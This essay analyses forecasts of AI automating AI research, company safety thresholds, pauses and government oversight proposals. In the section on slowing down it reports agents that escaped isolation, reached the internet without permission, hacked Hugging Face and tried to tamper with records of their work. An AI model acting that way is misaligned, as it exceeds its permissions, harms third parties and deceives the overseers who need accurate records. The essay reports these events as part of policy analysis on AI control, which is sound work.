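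One company researcher assumed that time horizons at 50% success would double every four months and guessed that five more doublings would bring them to 40 hours. That would take 20 months, until spring 2027. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available in November 2026 is slightly ahead of this schedule.

There is reason for some caution about the counts. Ten of the 25 people came through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven had published on the subject. Claude sorted the answers for the paper's charts, whose totals don't always match the text. In the abstract, for example, 17 of 25 people expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use, but in the chart it was 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

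### What larger panels expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, executives, economists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In April and May 2026, its organisers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a commercial system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

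In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and expects it in 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance moves the median date to about 2058. The definition covers lawyers and accountants as well as AI researchers. Someone could expect full automation of AI research in 2030 and AGI in 2050 only if they thought automated researchers would need a long time to master everyone else's work.

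In a much smaller survey, METR (2025) and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about acceleration directly. The respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

The participants then had to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about whether AI would become that capable, rather than what would follow if it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites these medians as evidence that experts disagree, but they come from only 18 participants, so they are weak evidence of what experts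 in general think. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but this doesn't settle the question because METR used a different measure and a more recent baseline.

In an older and much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents read an argument for an intelligence explosion, which held that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could cause "technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of technology within two years of human-level AI was only 20%.

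The table compares the main dates. None of them is for the automation of AI research alone.

| Who answered | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
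| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Volunteers in an online survey about 2025 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which was open to anyone. People who choose to forecast AI are probably more likely than most to expect rapid progress.

### How much the wording matters

The 69-year gap between the two 2023 answers is hard to explain as a difference in beliefs about AI. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" meant the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

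Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the answers about occupations and tasks, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Before answering the question about occupations, researchers had to think about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them how many details a machine would have to handle. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

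How researchers had to express their uncertainty also changed the dates, though by fewer years. Some gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the chance of it arriving by fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50% date 34 years away. A careful researcher with settled views should give the same date either way, so most participants evidently had no such views. This is unsurprising, as fewer than 8% said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive.

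In 2025, the newer panel's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and panelists estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each as closest to reality. Experts gave an average of 23% for rapid progress. The blogger titotal pointed out that this isn't the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to wrongly call it rapid, the average would still be 23%.

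The 2026 question about AGI has the same weakness. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks most of the panel will take five years to admit it, should answer 2040.

### Jack Clark's forecast for 2028

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the best-known forecast from inside an AI company in *Import AI 455* (2026). He gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement, and a 30% chance for 2027. He told Axios that a person would be able to ask such a system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so alone.

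Clark argues that AI is improving quickly at most of the skills that AI research needs, and that most of that research doesn't need brilliant ideas. Researchers usually take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks and fix it. New designs such as the transformer are rare. AI could therefore keep improving itself through routine engineering, though more slowly than if it could also invent new methods.

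Clark accepts that each public benchmark has flaws, but relies on the overall trend across many of them as evidence that AI skills are improving. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. AI agents can also now supervise other agents on large projects.

The most relevant of these tests is probably PostTrainBench, in which an agent has to improve a small existing model through further training. By April 2026, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human experts at AI companies had trained. That is impressive for an unaided agent, but it is still far from training a leading model from scratch, which costs much more and which Clark agrees may be harder to automate. He expects the whole process to work first on a smaller model, within a year or two.

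Clark's 60% doesn't come from a calculation. He gave a lower figure, 30%, for 2027 because AI hadn't yet shown the kind of creativity that transforms a field. His best examples at the time were modest. A team had set a Google model to work on about 700 open mathematical problems, and it produced 13 solutions, one of which the team considered interesting. Four months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. By Clark's reasoning, that should raise the 30%, though perhaps not by much, because a computer can check a proof but not a research agenda. Human researchers also rejected Claude's papers in the shadow evaluations, which is a reason for more caution.

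Clark thinks that if an AI hasn't built its own successor by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in current methods. That seems too strong, because a company might have a capable system and still refuse to let it spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an unsupervised training run, or a shortage of chips might delay the attempt by a year. The claim is also harder to judge because Clark writes both about an AI that "could plausibly" build its successor and about one actually doing so.

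### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it hasn't published a probability of meeting that target. A company sets a target to tell staff and investors what it is trying to do, and may deliberately choose one that it has only a 30% chance of reaching. News reports often treat OpenAI's date as a forecast, though a forecast should be the forecaster's honest estimate. The Information, for instance, called the original announcement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, a "very specific prediction".

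OpenAI comes closest to a forecast in its description of its main goals, where it states an "internal belief" that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" working with its staff. A significant fraction could be less than half, so the belief could prove correct before AI did most of the research. OpenAI also wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, so the target is short of full automation. Clark's forecast and OpenAI's target both fall in 2028, but they concern very different events.

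By its own measurements, OpenAI met its earlier deadline for an automated research intern. But it defined an intern without specifying how often the system has to succeed, so it has a lot of freedom to decide when it has met the goal. An "automated AI researcher" is even harder to define.

If the 50% time horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates on internal tasks keeps doubling every four months, it will be about 38 hours by March 2028. Agents would then finish half of the week-long tasks that researchers gave them. A company could reasonably call such a system an automated researcher, although its human researchers would still have a lot of work to do.

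### Commercial interest and the choice of experts

Companies can benefit from giving early dates, because an investor who believes that AI will soon do the work of thousands of researchers has a good reason to pay for more chips. Clark reports that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to automate AI research. One start-up founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and manage their investors' expectations.

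This doesn't make the dates wrong. Clark calls his conclusion "reluctant", and companies don't usually sell a product by warning that it could escape human control, although the warning does make the product sound powerful. People with less to gain have expressed similar views. Chan and colleagues, who take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years, include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three prominent researchers with university posts, as well as Pachocki and Clark.

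The experts who answer surveys aren't a neutral sample either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this by paying people $50 and telling them little about the topic in advance. They found no sign of a strong bias, but the share of people working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. If company researchers expect faster progress, as they did in the 25 interviews, the survey's dates may be somewhat late.

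Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how well-known forecasters' dates changed between 2023 and 2026. However, it can include only people who have published at least two precise dates, so it leaves out those who publish none because they think forecasting such dates is foolish.

There is no ideal group to ask. Researchers who have thought hard about an intelligence explosion often did so because they already found it plausible. Researchers who haven't thought hard about it may answer differently depending on the order of the questions.

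### What the critics argue

**Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor**, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a new ability takes decades to change the world, because someone has to turn it into a reliable product and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs, which took about 40 years. Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. In AI research, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the number of papers has grown very quickly without a clear increase in new ideas, because researchers crowd around popular topics.

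One reply is that AI research can avoid most of these delays, because an AI company can use its new model on the day it finishes training, without a sales team or a regulator's approval. Events in 2026 support this. The share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year, much faster than electric motors spread.

But evidence from 2026 also supports the critics' distinction between ability and results. Anthropic's staff felt about 12 times as productive while the company's models improved roughly twice as fast, and OpenAI's agents do much worse on internal tasks than on benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore more convincing about how long AI will take to transform hospitals and courts than about when it will do most AI research. An expert who gives 2050 for AGI may be predicting when AI will transform institutions like hospitals.

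In a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, AI researcher **François Chollet** argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, tools and a culture, and isn't a quantity inside a brain that can grow without limit. A person raised without language or other people wouldn't become a scientist, however good their brain. Most human problem-solving ability lies in books, institutions and machines that billions of people have built, so a single cleverer mind couldn't suddenly outdo them. Chollet adds that science already improves its own tools, yet seems to advance at a steady pace while using far more people and money.

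Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that evolution shaped human brains for life on the savannah, yet people still reached the Moon. He argued that surroundings matter, but that a better brain can do much more with the same ones, as comparing people with chimpanzees shows.

Chollet's argument explains a good deal about current AI. Agents do best where people have built them a suitable environment with a clear score, and they fail on short tasks at OpenAI, probably because they lack context that any colleague would have. The Navier–Stokes agents also started from an approach that two mathematicians had spent years developing. Still, the argument doesn't rule out an explosion. Anthropic's agents already have a rich environment in the company's code, chips and past results, and they can help improve it. Chollet's argument also can't settle whether science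 advances steadily because problems get harder or because there are too few researchers, which is the same question as whether r is above 1.

The philosopher **David Thorstad** gives the most systematic criticism in his 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, which its supporters haven't provided. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up the rest, and that physics limits how far hardware can improve. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. For example, for decades each equal gain in the strength of chess programs required multiplying their computing power.

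Recent evidence supports several of these points. Each fixed gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also required multiplying computing power. Naam's calculation that the current loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself fits Thorstad's view. But a steady rise on an index can still produce accelerating research if each point is worth more than the one before. For example, a ten-point gain might turn an assistant that needs constant correction into one that finishes the job, which could matter far more to a company than an earlier ten-point gain.

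Thorstad's argument is strongest against the claim that acceleration will continue until machines far surpass people. It is weaker against the claim of a short burst that compresses three or four years of progress into one, because the gains would need to outpace the increasing difficulty only temporarily. METR's finding at Anthropic makes such a burst more plausible but adds little support for sustained acceleration.

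Jonathan Zittrain's question about what counts as a "better" AI is a problem for anyone who gives a firm date, because a date is useful only if people can agree whether the event has happened. The AI Futures Project, for instance, changed its verdict on *AI 2027* partly because it began measuring AI's effect on research speed in a new way. Forecasters can reduce the problem by naming an observable event, but the clearest tests are often ones that no company would carry out, such as Cotra's test of firing the whole technical staff.

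### How earlier predictions turned out

Early predictions of human-level machines were mostly far too optimistic. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Good also wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The 30 years ended in 2023, when the best public model, GPT-4, had a time horizon of about four minutes. AI now surpasses nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but Vinge meant general intelligence greater than a person's, and AI that still needs people to choose its research projects doesn't qualify. If the AI Futures Project's newest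 dates are right, superhuman intelligence will arrive two or three years before Vinge's range ends.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil gave 2045 as the date of a much larger change, when the machine intelligence created in a year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence when he wrote the book. Events in 2026 can't confirm or refute that prediction. His date for human-level AI, 2029, will be a better test. It seemed extreme to many researchers when the book came out and is now later than some company forecasts.

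However, Kurzweil's record on details is poor. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged more than half of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 to be false. Kurzweil and Vinge both relied on the growth of computing power. They predicted that growth successfully, but they couldn't infer from it when researchers would learn to turn the power into useful software.

More recent forecasters have usually made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that, across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.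 The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they don't underestimate progress in every field.

The newer expert panel has had similar trouble:

- **Mathematics.** In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year. OpenAI's agents did it in roughly a year.
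- **Programming.** In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a hard set of programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The result is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five.
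- **Time horizons.** In spring 2026, the median expert expected the 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey had even closed. The same experts expected eight hours by 2030, and Naam's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is already 11.

All three questions concern benchmarks or well-defined problems, where AI has improved fastest. They are a good reason to move the panel's benchmark forecasts earlier, but a weaker reason to move its date for AGI, since an AI can pass every test on the list and still be unable to do a lawyer's whole job.

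People who forecast the short term well aren't necessarily right about long-term dates. When Epoch AI checked forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups had largely agreed about that year's benchmark scores. They disagreed about how much those scores would matter outside the tests, and one year was too short to show which group was right.

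## Decisions that could delay automation

People at AI companies still decide how much research to delegate to AI and when to start or stop a training run. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work, though only for weeks at a time. Most forecasts of automated research assume that companies will automate as fast as they can. Lifland's date of 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, for instance, holds only if nobody deliberately slows development.

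A company can delay the majority-contribution threshold by keeping people in charge of more projects, because that threshold depends on what AI actually does. Full automation depends instead on what AI is able to do, so training the next model later delays it directly, while limiting how staff use a model has little direct effect.

### Company thresholds for automated research

OpenAI warned in its first safety framework, from 2023, that self-improving AI could advance faster than people could react, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The leading companies now have policies that define how much research automation calls for extra precautions. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds in the table come from the companies' 2025 frameworks. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so its thresholds may have changed.

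| Policy | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles in pace and AI is a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
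| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI's "Critical" level has the strictest consequence, a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a review of the safety case before both company-wide rollout and public release.

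*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions of Anthropic's doubling test. Anthropic must observe or expect two years of baseline progress in one year. The baseline is both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

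Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that it takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten by now, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. For example, suppose better software and larger training runs each contributed half of past progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If research also depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, tripling its pace through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

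By this reasoning, a company that meets Anthropic's test has already changed enormously, but it could still fall well short of OpenAI's "Critical" level, which requires a fivefold speedup unless AI is already a superhuman scientist. The same year of progress could therefore trigger Anthropic's precautions but not OpenAI's.

### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold crossed

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but not with Anthropic's argument for it. Besides weaknesses in the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the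 report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic's current policy took effect in July, and its doubling test covers partial automation. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put its acceleration below a factor of 2. METR replied in November that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, however, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by July.

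Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so its changing view also appears in documents for investors. On 26 October, it warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR published its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

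On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, not about where the company's research is heading.

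Using expectations is sensible, since the research behind a faster trend is finished by the time the trend shows up in benchmark scores. But it makes the decision harder to check than one based on past scores, which METR could examine. Anthropic hasn't told the public which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material it removed from METR's report.

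Crossing the threshold has not required Anthropic to slow down. Zinner describes plans to record all critical development work and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company completed a related goal, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounties combined.

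The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those alone.

### From an option to pause to an actual delay

On 5 June, Anthropic said the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work, as Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports. It did not offer to pause alone. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humans May Soon Lose Control'*, it argued that a pause by one company would only change which company led, and asked for a joint arrangement that others could verify.

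Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* collected reactions to the company's call for a slowdown. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of warning about disaster and then racing ahead. AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal rhetoric, made before a share sale, that required Anthropic to give up nothing. The political economist Andrew Hall was more sympathetic and thought the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently. The call bound nobody, so its main effect was to show that a leading company would discuss a pause in public.

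In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models and warned that self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The essay's clearest result was Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman also backed giving evaluators the same access as employees, according to Scripps News. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

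OpenAI paused some of its work twice, though not because of Amodei's appeal. The first pause, which Axios reported on 18 August, halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The second came after a research model gained limited internet access, and halted training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Together the pauses lasted less than four weeks, so they can hardly have delayed automation.

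The rules that followed may matter more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass a review before staff can use it. Models usually start helping to build their successors at that point, so each review gives the company a chance to delay the next model.

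Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, saying it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to security and safety projects and that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, would follow. If those people stay in their new jobs, the transfers could slow capabilities research for longer than the six-week delay does.

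Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the new run begin. Anthropic had also listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October prospectus, before presenting it as an act of caution. But false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so even this critic accepts that the company postponed something. The stronger objection is that only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough for it to resume.

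A joint slowdown would need a shared measure of pace. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions that in November OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is simple to calculate, but it describes pretraining and could miss much of what models gain from later reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still speed up.

### What a waiting period would do

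Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

A wait adds to the generation time, so its effect depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. The table assumes that each generation makes software 50% better and that research stops during the wait.

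| Waiting period | Yearly improvement if the rest of the cycle takes 90 days | Yearly improvement if it takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 times | 2.7 million times |
| 14 days | 4.1 times | about 480 times |
| 60 days | 2.7 times | 8.3 times |
| 90 days | 2.3 times | 4.4 times |

When training runs take about three months, a 14-day wait makes little difference. If AI shortened the rest of the cycle to ten days, the same wait would prevent most of the acceleration. Computing would still grow 480-fold in a year, which would be alarming. Even then, a 90-day wait would keep growth below today's hypothetical rate. A waiting period works best as protection against the fastest scenarios, and it would be easier to adopt now, while it would slow companies down relatively little.

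The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait. Anthropic also exempts safety, security and alignment work. The boundary is unclear, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also makes it a better research assistant. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself. Embedded evaluators could check how the company uses its new models if they can see the internal records and are free to report a breach.

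### Proposals for governments

On the day of Amodei's announcement, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his warning of a tipping point at which AI would improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

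The proposal's weakness is that "control" could mean many things. If AI did all of a company's research while three people watched and could switch it off, humans would be in control on paper, but those three might not understand the work well enough to know when to stop it. Anthropic's prospectus warns that parts of its research could become too difficult for any group of people to understand. A compact that required people to approve each new training run, for example, would limit the pace more than a general promise of oversight.

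Amodei wants legislation that would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step. Mathur lists limits on recursive self-improvement and the pace of development among the plan's five principles. Rules that cover only public releases would have little effect on recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

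Chan and colleagues give the most detailed proposals, which fall under three priorities.

**Reporting** comes first because governments can't see most of what happens inside AI companies. Existing laws either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. Chan and colleagues suggest that the leading companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would improve estimates of r. Companies could also report AI's share of research contributions, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and incidents involving internal systems. Independent inspectors might work inside the companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants.

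Governments could use **pacing** measures to slow research if the evidence became worrying. They could make further development conditional on adequate monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could also prepare to pause particular research jobs at data centres. International limits would need verification, so Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools before negotiating an agreement.

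**Preparation** covers what governments should do if an explosion happens anyway. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control, along with better medical defences against AI-designed viruses. They also want courts, legislatures and citizens to have AI tools good enough to check a government that uses AI. Many of these safeguards take years to build, so it would probably be too late to start once an explosion had begun.

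### Arguments over slowing down

There is a case for slowing down even if an explosion is unlikely. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice mistakes and may lose the expertise to recognise them. Chan and colleagues give an example from 2026, when OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another. The agents made contact through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their work. Anthropic adds that rare faults could become more common as models build their successors, while people understand them less.

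Slower progress would also give people more time to build defences and decide who should control the most powerful systems. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might attack first to prevent this. But AI could also speed up safety research, and its gains might stay limited to fields such as mathematics for years. Either would weaken the case for a long delay.

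An explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and delaying it would postpone those benefits. Waiting six weeks would postpone them by roughly six weeks, whereas losing control of AI might be permanent, so even a small reduction in that risk could justify a short wait. The same reasoning doesn't justify an indefinite halt, particularly if nobody has said what research or evidence would end it.

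Competition is the strongest practical objection to slowing down. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart and that the United States is 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks while its rivals continued. By these figures, American companies acting together could slow down for perhaps half a year before Chinese developers caught up. A longer slowdown would need an agreement with China, and each side would need a way to tell whether the other was training a new model.

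A government could also abuse the power to stop research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government slow every company except one it favours, which would create the concentration of power that the rules were supposed to prevent. Published criteria that apply to every company above the same threshold and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce this danger. But appeals take time, and a regulator trying to stop a dangerous training run may have only days.

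Reporting requirements avoid most of these objections because they don't delay anyone's research. Companies may object that the details would help their rivals, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report, but a regulator could receive them in confidence. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let lawmakers examine the evidence for the acceleration before deciding whether to slow it.
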